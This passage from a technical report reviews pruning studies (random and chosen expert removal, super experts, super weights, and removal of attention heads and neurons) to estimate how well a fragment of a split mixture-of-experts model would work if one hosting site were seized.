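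The last column shows what could happen to a site with the less-used half. The GSM8K score falls to 11.1 percent, about a sixth of the full model's score, even though the site has as many experts as before. Removing the busiest experts in each layer separately would probably do more harm. Li and colleagues added up the counts over all layers before ranking the expert numbers, so a number that was busy in one layer and idle in another got a middling rank.

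The test has two large gaps. Nine of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none requires the model to write a program or a long text. Li and colleagues also never removed more than half of the experts, so their results cover a model divided between two sites but not among four or eight.

### Random removal in other models

Other models do far worse. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared their pruning method with several others, including random removal. For random removal, they drew the surviving experts independently in each layer, which is close to what an arbitrary division between sites would do. Their two main tests, which require long written solutions, are MATH-500, with 500 competition-style maths problems, and a version of LiveCodeBench with 268 programming problems.

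Alibaba's open models Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B have 128 experts per layer, and each token uses eight of them. The full models solve 96 and 98 percent of MATH-500 problems. With a random half of their experts, Qwen3-30B solves none and Qwen3-235B solves 0.6 percent. With three quarters of their experts, neither solves any LiveCodeBench problems, while the full models solve 61 and 67 percent. If all experts were equally likely to be picked, a site holding three quarters of them would have, on average, six of the eight experts a token uses in a layer. It would have all eight in a given layer only 9 percent of the time.

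GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, loses its abilities more gradually. It has 128 routed experts per layer and a shared expert, which the experiment leaves in place. The full model solves 98 percent of MATH-500. This falls to 27 percent when a random half of the routed experts remains, 5 percent when three eighths remain and 1.4 percent when a quarter remains. On LiveCodeBench, the score falls from 65 percent to 22 percent with three quarters of the experts remaining, and to 0.5 percent with half. The 27 percent on MATH-500 is an average over three random draws with a standard error of 7 points, so the score depends a good deal on which half remains.

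Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, has only eight experts per layer and uses two per token. It was too weak for the harder tests, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On GSM8K it scores 48 percent with all eight experts, 20 percent with six chosen at random and 3 percent with four. On MBPP the scores are 59, 40 and 8 percent. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) reports that removing two random experts per layer from a version of Mixtral raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.78 to 8.31. Roughly, the full model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely options, and the reduced model as if it were choosing among eight.

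Qwen3 also fails when random neurons inside its experts are deleted, as it does when random whole experts are removed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports scores of at most 0.61 percent on two coding tests and MATH-500 after deleting a random quarter of these neurons.

### Why the tests disagree

The results for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 differ partly because the tests differed. Longer answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues collected about 524,000 tokens of worked solutions from each Qwen3 model. For Qwen3-30B, these covered 77 maths problems, or about 6,800 tokens each. GSM8K problems with Mixtral's answers averaged about 210 tokens. If a damaged model made mistakes that ruined the answer at random, averaging one per 1,000 tokens, it would avoid them 81 percent of the time over 210 tokens but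 only 0.1 percent of the time over 6,800. Reasoning models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the real effect of length is probably weaker.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, show how much the type of test matters within a single model. They pruned three small models with 64 routed experts per layer: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. They ran general text through each full model and removed the experts that scored lowest on a measure combining how often the router uses an expert and how much the expert's output varies. The table gives the results, in percent, when the router picks the next-best remaining experts. The multiple-choice score averages nine tests, on which guessing gives about 40.5.

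| Model | Multiple choice: all experts | Three quarters | Half | Quarter | GSM8K: all experts | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8 | 62.7 | 51.5 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 51.8 | 37.5 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Moonlight | 71.5 | 68.7 | 60.1 | 45.5 | 73.8 | 42.8 | 1.5 |

With a quarter of its experts removed, OLMoE scores nearly as well as the full model on multiple choice but solves hardly any maths problems. Programming suffers even more. At the same level of removal, OLMoE and Moonlight solve at most 1.2 percent of MBPP, and many of the programs they write are not valid Python. With half the experts removed, none of the tested models solves any problem in HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks.

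Multiple-choice scores can also understate how much knowledge a damaged model retains. In one version of the experiment, Moonlight with half its experts answered "A" to 93 percent of MMLU questions. Ali and colleagues found that correcting for this kind of bias toward one letter could raise a pruned model's MMLU score, in one case from 29 to 38 percent. A state that seized such a model might get useful answers from it with similar simple corrections, but the corrections would not restore its ability to write working code.

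The type of test explains only part of the difference between results. DeepSeek-V3 keeps 82 percent of its GSM8K score with half its experts, while Mixtral keeps 6 percent with a random half. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a much smaller model from the same company, keeps 17 percent, even though Ali and colleagues chose which experts to remove. So DeepSeek-V3 is unusually resistant to losing experts, perhaps partly because of its size and design. Another large model may not hold up as well, and DeepSeek-V3 itself may not be able to solve long problems after losing experts.

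### How engineers choose which experts to keep

Developers who use expert pruning normally try to harm the model as little as possible. They run sample text, called calibration data, through the full model and record what each expert does. Then they keep the experts that seem most important in each layer.

Frequency pruning keeps the experts that the router picks most often. It is simple, but it ignores what the experts contribute. REAP, which *REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced, instead scores an expert *e* by

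S = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the expert's output for a token, ‖f(x)‖ is the length of that output, and g(x) is the weight with which it enters the layer's sum. The average covers only the tokens for which the router picked the expert. Suppose expert A processes 10,000 calibration tokens with an average weighted output of length 0.5, and expert B processes 200 tokens with an average of 6. Frequency pruning would keep A, while REAP would keep B, which works rarely but makes a large difference when it does.

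Both methods score each expert separately. HOPE, developed by Tseng and colleagues, also counts how strongly pairs of experts contribute to the same tokens. For each layer, it builds a table F with each expert's own contribution on the diagonal and the joint contributions elsewhere, then removes the set of experts whose entries have the lowest total. Suppose experts A, B and C have diagonal entries of 4, 4 and 5, the joint entry for A and B is 3, and the other joint entries are zero. If two experts must be removed, individual scores would select A and B. But that pair's total is 4 + 4 + 2 × 3 = 14, because the joint entry appears twice in the table. A and C total 9, as do B and C, so HOPE removes one of those pairs instead.

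Reconstruction-based selection looks directly at the layer's output. It searches for the set of experts that minimises

average of ‖y(x) − ŷ(x)‖²,

where y is the output of the full layer and ŷ the output with only the chosen experts. In Mixtral there are just 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, so a computer can try them all. With 64 of 128 experts there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways. OptEP, the method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, gets around this by giving each expert a number between 0 and 1 that scales its router score. All the numbers start at 0.5. The method then adjusts them in 50 small steps that reduce the error, and keeps the experts with the highest numbers. On Mixtral, this comes within three percentage points of trying every combination.

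OptEP can also adjust the surviving experts to make up for the missing ones. Write θ for the survivors' original weights and θ′ for the new ones. Layer by layer, the weight update minimises

average of ‖y(x) − ŷ(x; θ′)‖² + λ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The first term pulls the smaller layer's output towards the full layer's. The second keeps the weights close to their original values, so that the experts don't adapt too narrowly to the sample text. Each layer receives its input from the pruned and updated layers before it, so it can also learn to compensate for their errors. For Qwen3-235B, the update takes 25 steps per layer on the same 524,000 tokens used for the selection, which is tiny compared with training a model.

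### What a good choice is worth

The next table compares random and chosen halves of the same models. The scores are percentages from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. The last column gives the scores for reconstruction-based selection combined with the weight update.

| Model and test | Full model | Random half | Most-used half | Half chosen by REAP | Half chosen by OptEP, then updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
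| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 60.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, MATH-500 | 97.6 | 0.6 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 66.7 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MATH-500 | 97.9 | 27.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, LiveCodeBench | 65.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 49.9 | 56.2 |
| Mixtral, GSM8K | 47.6 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 28.2 |
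| Mixtral, MBPP | 59.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 25.1 | 39.5 |

Even in smaller fragments, the same number of experts can amount to a nearly complete model or a useless one, depending on which experts are kept. Qwen3-235B solves 97.60 percent of MATH-500 with all its experts, but only 0.67 percent with a random quarter of them. With the same number of experts, it solves 84.07 percent if REAP chooses them, 91.87 percent with OptEP, and 94.67 percent after the weight update.

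Even with careful selection, performance dropped substantially below a quarter of the experts, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues didn't report results for smaller fragments. For programming, their smallest fragments of the Qwen3 models had three eighths of the experts. Mixtral performs much worse with only half its experts, perhaps because each of its eight experts does work that a model with 128 smaller experts would spread over many of them. An eight-way split would leave each site with an eighth of the experts, too few for a good model even if the site could choose which ones.

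The column for the most-used half matters for a site that holds duplicates of busy experts. Such a site would usually do better than one with a random set, but not reliably, because some rarely used experts are evidently indispensable. Qwen3-235B solves 93 percent of MATH-500 with the 64 most-used of its 128 experts, but 0.3 percent with the 48 most-used. *REAP the Experts* found a similar failure in Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi-K2 scored between 0 and 18 percent on a range of coding tests after frequency pruning removed half of its experts, and between 43 and 92 percent after REAP removed half.

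A model with a well-chosen half of its experts can also handle longer tasks than maths problems. Tseng and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model works as an agent on realistic software engineering problems. They calibrated separately on coding exercises and on records of agents solving software problems. The full GLM-4.5-Air solves 28.7 percent of the tasks, and with the half of its experts that HOPE keeps, it solves 28.9 percent with either calibration set. With the most-used half of its experts, it solves none after calibration on the exercises and 1.7 percent after calibration on the agent records. The full Qwen3.5-122B, a later Alibaba model, solves 50.2 percent, and with HOPE it solves 43.8 or 50.6 percent, depending on the calibration set.

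### What a pruned model loses

These results look best on tasks that resemble the calibration data. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated separately for maths and for programming, so their maths models and programming models keep different experts. They calibrated only on solutions that the full model had got right. They didn't test the maths models on programming, or either kind on unrelated tasks.

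Tseng and colleagues ran a wider range of tests and found large losses in some areas. When HOPE, calibrated on coding exercises, removed half the experts of Qwen3.5-35B, the model's GSM8K score stayed above 90 percent, but its MMLU score fell from 65 to 30 percent, not far above guessing. REAP left the MMLU score at 50 percent but lowered the LiveCodeBench score more than HOPE did. GLM-4.5-Air's score on PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things that are often obscure, fell from 30 to 21 percent when HOPE removed only a tenth of the experts, and to 7 percent when it removed half.

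Some of these figures should be treated with caution. The full GLM-4.5-Air scores only 33 percent on MMLU in this set-up, and its score on a maths test doubles after REAP removes half the experts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that pruning can specialise a model by removing experts that add noise, but a change that large may also be related to how the test presents questions and marks answers. The fall in PopQA scores is easier to interpret because it is steep from the first tenth of experts removed and occurs with every pruning method.

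Removing experts can also damage a model's ability in a particular language. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) pruned several models, using calibration data in different languages to choose which experts to remove. The models kept their English comparatively well whichever calibration language was used, but they kept their Lithuanian only when the data included Lithuanian. With a quarter of its experts removed on the basis of English parliamentary text, Qwen3-30B did no better than guessing on a Lithuanian reading test. Removing half of the experts rather than a quarter made the average losses between 2.4 and 6.9 times as large. Even with Lithuanian calibration data, models with half of their experts removed lost 6 to 15 points on the reading test, apart from Google's Gemma 4, which collapsed.

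Calibration data affects which experts are kept. Ali and colleagues removed half of the experts after calibrating on either general text or GSM8K's training problems. About a third of the removed set differed between the two, compared with only 4 to 6 percent between different samples of general text. OLMoE with half its experts scored 0.7 percent on GSM8K after calibration on general text and 44.3 percent after calibration on the maths problems, close to the full model's 45.5 percent. Only the calibration data differed between the two halved models, and neither was retrained.

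### Why a seized site would do worse

The performance of a pruned model is a practical upper bound on what a seized subset of experts of the same size could do without retraining, because pruning has two advantages that a seizure lacks. A better method of selecting experts may still raise that bound.

One requirement of these methods is access to the full model. Frequency counts, REAP scores and HOPE's table depend on running sample text through a model with every expert present. A seized site could run text only through its fragment. From the second mixture-of-experts layer on, its experts would receive distorted vectors, and the site would get no information about the outputs of the experts it lacks. OptEP's weight update depends on the full model even more directly, because its target y(x) is the output of a layer with all its experts, which the site cannot compute. The site could instead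 train its experts on ordinary text, but that is a different and slower process.

The other advantage is being able to choose which experts to keep. A state gets whatever experts the operator placed at the site. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, and a good selection method would keep a particular 64. A random half contains 32 of those 64 on average, and the chance that it contains all of them is one in 2.4 × 10³⁷. Even if the state found records on the site's servers of how often the model used each expert, they would not help much, because they might show which missing experts were important but the state still wouldn't have those experts.

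If one of two sites held the half of the experts that a pruning method would keep, the other would hold the half it would discard. Li and colleagues' test, which removed the most-used experts, approximates the second site's position. Partners who wanted neither site's half to work on its own would therefore divide the important experts evenly. They would have to measure importance on several kinds of text, because a division that is even for maths may be uneven for programming or for a particular language.

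Optimising for speed could instead make one site's experts more useful on their own. To reduce traffic across the border, an operator might place experts near the users whose text activates them most. Each site would then hold experts partly selected for its own country's language and typical tasks. A state that seized the site would get something closer to a pruned model calibrated on its own users' text than to a random subset of experts. None of these experiments tests such a placement, but OLMoE's results on GSM8K show how much it could matter.

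A seized site can still choose how to weight the experts it has. It can rescale their scores to add up to 1 or, because it holds the complete router, leave them as they would have been in the full model. Ali and colleagues found that with half the experts missing, the better option is the one the model used in training. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't rescale scores in training, and rescaling them after pruning lowered their results on the multiple-choice tests by 3.4 and 4.7 points. Moonlight does rescale them, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and did 1.7 points better when rescaling continued after pruning. Using the right setting takes no extra resources, but the few points it adds are much smaller than the gap between random and chosen experts.

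## Why some models survive random expert loss and others fail

DeepSeek-V3 keeps most of its benchmark scores with every second expert missing, while Qwen3-30B solves no maths problems with a random half of its experts. A state that seized half of a model's experts might get either result. Part of the gap comes from the two studies using different tests, and part probably comes from super experts, a handful whose removal damages the whole model far more than their size would suggest.

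### Differences in design and testing

The number of experts can't be the main cause. Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5-Air have the same number of routed experts per layer, but when each keeps only a random half of them, only GLM-4.5-Air still solves some of the MATH-500 problems. Larger models don't necessarily do better either. Qwen3-235B has almost eight times as many weights as Qwen3-30B and fails almost as completely.

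Shared experts are a more plausible explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5-Air have one in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the Qwen3 models have none. In the usual layout, each site has a copy of the shared experts, so part of every layer's feed-forward network survives however the routed experts are divided. But Mixtral has no shared experts and still loses its abilities gradually, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite has them and loses most of its GSM8K score even when it keeps a deliberately chosen half of its routed experts.

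The studies also removed experts in different patterns. Li and colleagues masked the same expert numbers in every layer, while Markovic-Voronov and colleagues drew a new random set for each layer. This should matter only in a model that relies on a few particular experts in different layers. Removing every even-numbered expert takes away all of those important experts if their numbers are even, but independent draws usually remove only some of them.

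Qwen3's tests also required much longer answers than DeepSeek-V3's. Neither study gave its model the other's tests, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the models rather than the tests. Research on super experts has given one damaged model both kinds of test, which can separate the two causes.

### How researchers find super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, ran sample text through several open models and recorded the largest number that each expert ever wrote into the residual stream. They count an expert as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

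1. Its largest output exceeds that of 99.5 percent of all experts in the model.
2. Its largest output exceeds a tenth of the highest value for any expert.
3. It is in one of the layers where extreme values first build up in the residual stream.

Qwen3-30B has 6,144 experts, and three of them qualify. Counting from zero, layers 1, 2 and 3 contain one each, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, compared with 64 for the next expert and 12 for the tenth. The same three stand out on sample text in English, Chinese, mathematics and computer code, both in the base model and in the versions that Alibaba trained further.

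Su and colleagues then ran the models without their super experts, skipping any that the router picked. The table shows the effect on perplexity and on a maths test.

| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Maths test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 8.70 | 59.86 | MATH-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 3.33 | 5.18 | MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 |
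| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 | 10.75 | GSM8K | 37.8 | 9.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3.84 | 6.23 | GSM8K | 57.3 | 24.3 |

Removing three other experts from the last layer of Qwen3-30B left its perplexity at 8.71. These experts also produce extreme outputs, but too late to affect the earlier layers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing two such experts raised perplexity only from 6.31 to 6.32. Removing as many random experts as there are super experts made almost no difference in any of the four models.

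The measured damage to Qwen3-30B also depended heavily on the test. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, losing the three experts lowered its score from 78 to 56 percent on MMLU, from 80 to 76 percent on easy science questions, and from 90 to 42 percent on GSM8K. When it reasoned at length without those experts, it scored 1.4 percent on MATH-500 and zero on both the AIME mathematics competition and the HumanEval programming tasks. In nearly every MATH-500 answer, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. If Su and colleagues had used only multiple-choice questions, they would have seen that the model was weaker but not that it could no longer finish a solution. Li and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 may understate the damage in the same way.

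### How three experts affect every layer

Super experts matter because of the way attention works. The weights that a head gives to earlier tokens always add up to 1, so an ordinary head can't ignore every token, even when none of them is relevant. Models learn a way around this in training, which Su and colleagues trace through the following steps:

1. The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text.
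2. The super experts write a few enormous numbers into that token's residual stream. In Qwen3-30B, the three experts build them up over three successive layers.
3. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the numbers stay there through nearly all later layers.
4. Before each attention sublayer, normalisation scales the first token's vector down to a standard size. The enormous numbers take up most of that size, and the token ends up with a very small value vector. Its key still matches the queries of other tokens well.
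5. Heads with nothing useful to add give most of their attention to the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B cut the attention its first token received by around 90 percent or more, in layer after layer. That attention goes to other tokens instead, and the heads add information that the model never learned to handle. Losing three small networks near the start of the model can therefore disturb attention almost everywhere, even though every site holds the attention weights in full.

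Unlike in this experiment, a site that masks missing experts leaves no gap, because the router picks the next-best expert. That substitute doesn't help if it doesn't produce the extreme values. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse when experts are masked in the router. The researchers adapted Qwen3-30B to label online comments using learned prompts, which are trained vectors that steer a model without changing its weights. They then masked the least-used half of the experts in each layer. In two of the adapted versions, this masked all three super experts, and none of the answers were readable. When the researchers masked equally many experts but spared those three, the two versions scored 0.803 and 0.768 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.816 and 0.805 with all experts.

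The number of tokens an expert processes is a poor guide to whether a site needs it. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that the super experts in Qwen3-30B process between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as an average expert, so an operator who duplicates the busiest experts at every site would often leave out the super experts. Super experts could also explain why Qwen3-235B does well with its 64 most-used experts per layer but fails with its 48 most-used, although neither study identifies super experts in that model.

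Other designs depend much less on super experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has two, but each of its attention heads has an extra learned setting that lets it attend to no token. Removing both experts raised the unadapted model's score from 0.631 to 0.660 and lowered the scores of adapted versions by at most about 0.06. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers of LongCat-Flash added penalties during training to suppress attention sinks and the extreme values behind them. Su and colleagues cite work by Alibaba's Qwen team in which a gate on each attention head had the same effect. A newer model may therefore have no super experts.

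### What DeepSeek-V3 may have kept

Su and colleagues list ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base as DeepSeek-V3. Five are routed experts: number 24 in layer 8, 190 in layer 12, 64 in layer 13, 202 in layer 14 and 64 in layer 33. The other five are the shared experts of layers 8, 14, 22, 33 and 35. Further training left the super experts unchanged in the models where Su and colleagues compared versions, so DeepSeek-V3 probably has the same ten.

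If so, and if both studies number experts the same way, Li and colleagues unknowingly removed all five routed super experts, because they masked every even-numbered expert and all five have even numbers. They didn't mask the shared experts. Expert 64 would also have been missing when they removed only every 64th expert, which lowered the model's scores by less than half a point on average. DeepSeek-V3 can apparently lose its routed super experts and still do well on short tests, perhaps because the shared experts maintain the attention sinks.

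This would explain why shared experts seem to help some models more than others. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has shared experts, but both of its super experts are routed, so a site can lose them. In DeepSeek-R1, half of the super experts are shared, so every site would keep those.

But Su and colleagues removed all ten experts at once, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when only the five routed ones are missing. The list is also less clear-cut than Qwen3-30B's. The two largest outputs in DeepSeek-R1 are 616 and 536, the third is 171, and the tenth is 67, barely above the cut-off of 62. Most of the effect may come from two experts, and if both are routed, the shared experts don't explain DeepSeek-V3's scores. Testing DeepSeek-V3 on long solutions with only its routed super experts missing would help settle the question.

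### Which site would hold them

Whether a seized site holds the super experts depends on how the operator distributes experts. The simplest way is to divide them in numerical order. The table shows how many of each model's routed super experts would then be at each of two sites, calculated from the published expert numbers rather than measured in an experiment.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Numbers of the routed super experts | At the site with the lower half | At the site with the upper half |
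|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 128 | 68, 92, 82 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 54, 38 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 24, 190, 64, 202, 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If Qwen3-30B's experts were split evenly and in order between two sites, the site with experts 64 to 127 would have all three super experts and the other would have none. With four sites, the one with experts 64 to 95 would have all three. With eight sites, the super experts would be split between two of them, one with expert 68 and the other with experts 82 and 92.

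Suppose the operator instead picks a random half of the experts in each layer for a site. The three super experts are in different layers, so the site has a 1 in 8 chance (½ × ½ × ½) of holding all three and the same chance of holding none. The chance of holding all three is 42 percent (0.75³) if the site has a random three quarters of the experts in each layer, and 1 in 64 if it has a random quarter.

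Partners could make a seized half of the model less useful by putting the super experts at different sites. Finding them takes one pass of sample text through the full model, and their positions hardly change afterwards. Separating them adds almost no overhead because there are so few. If partners divide the experts in numerical order without checking where the super experts are, one government could end up with all of them by accident.

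### Why super experts are not the whole explanation

When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues kept a random set of experts in Qwen3-30B, the model scored exactly zero in all 18 runs, three for each of six combinations of test and number of experts kept. If losing super experts were the only cause, any run that happened to keep all three super experts should have scored well.

Bad luck could just about explain this if losing any one of the three super experts breaks the model. With three quarters of the experts kept, the chance that none of the three runs kept all three super experts is 0.58³, or 19 percent. The chance that none of the 18 runs overall kept all three is about 6 percent, assuming the draws were independent.

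If a model fails only when all three super experts are missing, which is the case that Aleksandrov and colleagues observed, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. A run that keeps three quarters of the experts would lose all three only 1 time in 64, and the chance of this happening in all three runs is about 1 in 260,000. It is unclear what happens when only one or two are missing. Su and colleagues found that removing one layer's super expert takes away that layer's contribution to the extreme values, but they report no test scores for partial losses.

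The loss of ordinary experts is therefore probably enough to ruin long answers in Qwen3-30B, at least in some of the runs. The experiment that spared the super experts is consistent with this because it removed the least-used half of each layer's experts, which on average handled only 2 to 13 percent of the routing. A random half would handle about 50 percent, so many more tokens would need substitutes. That experiment's task also required only a short list of labels. Removing random halves while always keeping the three super experts would show how much each kind of loss contributes.

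Mixtral's results weakly suggest that a single expert can decide the outcome. With a random four of eight experts kept in each layer, its MBPP scores averaged 7.7 percent over five runs, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Four runs at 3 percent and one at 26, for example, would produce a spread that large, and 26 percent is about what Mixtral scores with a well-chosen half of its experts. But with so few experts in the model, a lucky draw of ordinary ones could also produce one high score.

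A state that seized a random half of a Qwen3-like model therefore could not assume it would work just because that half included the super experts. Losing them makes failure much more likely, but the model can also fail for other reasons.

### Single weights and tensor slices

Models without separate experts have an even more concentrated weak point. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the average score on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights to zero raised perplexity only to 6.08. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the full model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent, but without that weight its top choice was "the", at 9 percent.

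These super weights produce the same kind of extreme values that super experts do. They are always among the outgoing weights of a feed-forward network, usually in an early layer. Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar weakness in much larger models, including one with 72 billion weights that collapsed when three of its neurons were masked.

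Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models, zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five collapsed. In five other models they zeroed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because super weights are often not the largest, and Yu and colleagues find them by looking for extreme values in the network's activity. Multiple-choice testing again showed little of the damage. In OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, perplexity rose 4,400-fold, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73 to 61 percent.

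Tensor parallelism keeps each neuron's outgoing weights together, so the site that holds a neuron also holds any super weight belonging to it. The super weight of Llama-7B belongs to neuron 7,003 of 11,008 in its layer. If two sites divide the neurons in numerical order, the site with the upper half has it. With eight sites, seven lack it. OLMo-1B has two super weights in the same layer, at neurons 1,710 and 8,041 of 8,192, so each half would contain one.

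Tensor parallelism can also split up a set of super experts that expert parallelism would keep together. Su and colleagues traced the extreme values in Qwen3-30B to one weight in each super expert, at neurons 711, 59 and 423 of 768. When they zeroed these three weights, the model got stuck repeating itself. If each expert's neurons were divided in numerical order between two tensor slices, one slice would have neuron 59 and the other would have neurons 423 and 711, so neither would have all three critical weights. A subset containing the upper half of the experts would have all three. Even a tensor slice that kept every critical weight would lack half of the ordinary heads and neurons.

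A site might be able to repair this damage. The extreme value is the same for every prompt, and when Yu and colleagues wrote it back into Llama-7B without restoring the weight, the model recovered about 42 percent of its lost accuracy. A state with only a fragment would have to find the right value by trial and error. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports that a small trained patch recovered about 93 percent of what OLMo-1B lost without its super weight. But the rest of that model was intact, so the patch had only one fault to correct.

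## Experiments that remove attention heads and neurons

Researchers often delete attention heads and neurons from a model, usually to shrink it or to learn what each part does. Deleting them at random from every layer produces something close to a tensor slice running alone.

The published scores are probably better than a seized slice would get, for four reasons. Most experiments remove between 10 and 50 percent of the heads or neurons, whereas each site lacks 50 percent when the model is split across two sites and 75 percent when it is split across four. The experiments often remove only heads or only neurons, but a tensor slice lacks some of both. Many studies test only the removal of chosen heads or neurons, and some retrain the model a little before testing it.

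### Random removal in a small model

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 to 70 percent of the heads or neurons from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The version they used has 117 million weights and 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the random removals, every layer lost the same share of its heads or neurons, as it would in a tensor slice, and they did not retrain the model. They measured perplexity on simple children's stories and accuracy on two narrow tasks, one about names and one about years.

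| Removed at random | Perplexity: heads | Perplexity: neurons | Names (%): heads | Names (%): neurons | Years (%): heads | Years (%): neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.54 | 11.54 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 30% | 140 | 102 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 49.9 | 33.8 |
| 50% | 141 | 300 | 31.0 | 38.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 538 | 1,126 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

With half of its attention heads removed, GPT-2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 141 equally likely options. With half of its neurons removed instead, the number is 300. A model this uncertain could hardly write a coherent sentence. If a model were split between two sites, each site would lack half of the heads and half of the neurons, so it would probably do worse than GPT-2 did in either experiment.

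Perplexity is almost the same after randomly removing 30 percent of the heads as after removing 50 percent, which suggests that it matters a good deal which heads are removed. The experiment used a single random seed, so another draw might give quite different numbers. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead removed the 30 percent of heads with the smallest query weights, perplexity rose only to 23. Removing 70 percent this way raised it to 84, still lower than after removing a random 30 percent. But applying the equivalent rule to 70 percent of the neurons produced a perplexity of 18,934, far worse than random removal, so a state or an operator could not assume that small weights are unimportant.

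The damage was greater in later layers, as the calculation for a single slice predicts. The researchers compared the model's internal vectors before and after removal, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two sets have the same structure. Removing half of the heads reduced similarity to 0.99 in the first four layers and 0.65 in the last four. Removing half of the neurons reduced it to 0.98 in the first four and 0.52 in the last four.

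The loss of attention sinks does not explain why removing neurons harms GPT-2. In the full model, heads give an average of 42 percent of their attention to the first token. This share rose to 52 percent with a random 30 percent of the neurons removed, and to 55 percent with 70 percent removed. The heads could still use the first token as a sink, so the harm came from other losses.

### How surviving heads can favour the wrong answer

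The task with names uses unfinished sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, John then gives a drink to someone, and the sentence stops before the name, which should be "Mary". The model is correct if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. After random removal, GPT-2 scored between 31 and 48 percent, which means it gave the wrong name the higher probability more often than not.

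Earlier research had traced GPT-2's answers on this task to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly like this:

1. Some heads detect that one name, John, occurs twice.
2. Other heads pass this on, which steers later heads away from John.
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

If the removal damages the first two steps but leaves some name movers in place, those heads still copy a name, without the information about which one to avoid. After 30 percent of the heads were removed at random, the name movers as a group pushed the output slightly towards the wrong name. A set of backup heads also pushed towards the wrong name, 60 percent as strongly as they had pushed towards the right one before the removal. Randomly removing neurons had a similar effect although it left every head intact, because the heads read vectors that the neurons help to write.

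In the clearest case, GPT-2 picked the right name only 17.7 percent of the time after 30 percent of its neurons were removed, chosen by the size of their weights. One name mover head gave 65 percent of its attention to the wrong name and 5 percent to the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the missing neurons had supplied the heads with the position of each name. But their explanation refers to losing the neurons with the largest weights, while their method removes those with the smallest, so the cause is less certain than the result.

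This model had a perplexity of 75, about half that of the model missing a random 30 percent of its heads, yet it gave wrong names far more often. Someone who tested a fragment only by its perplexity could therefore overlook such errors. A user who noticed the pattern could in principle reverse the model's answers to two-option questions, but would have to know which kinds of question the pattern affected.

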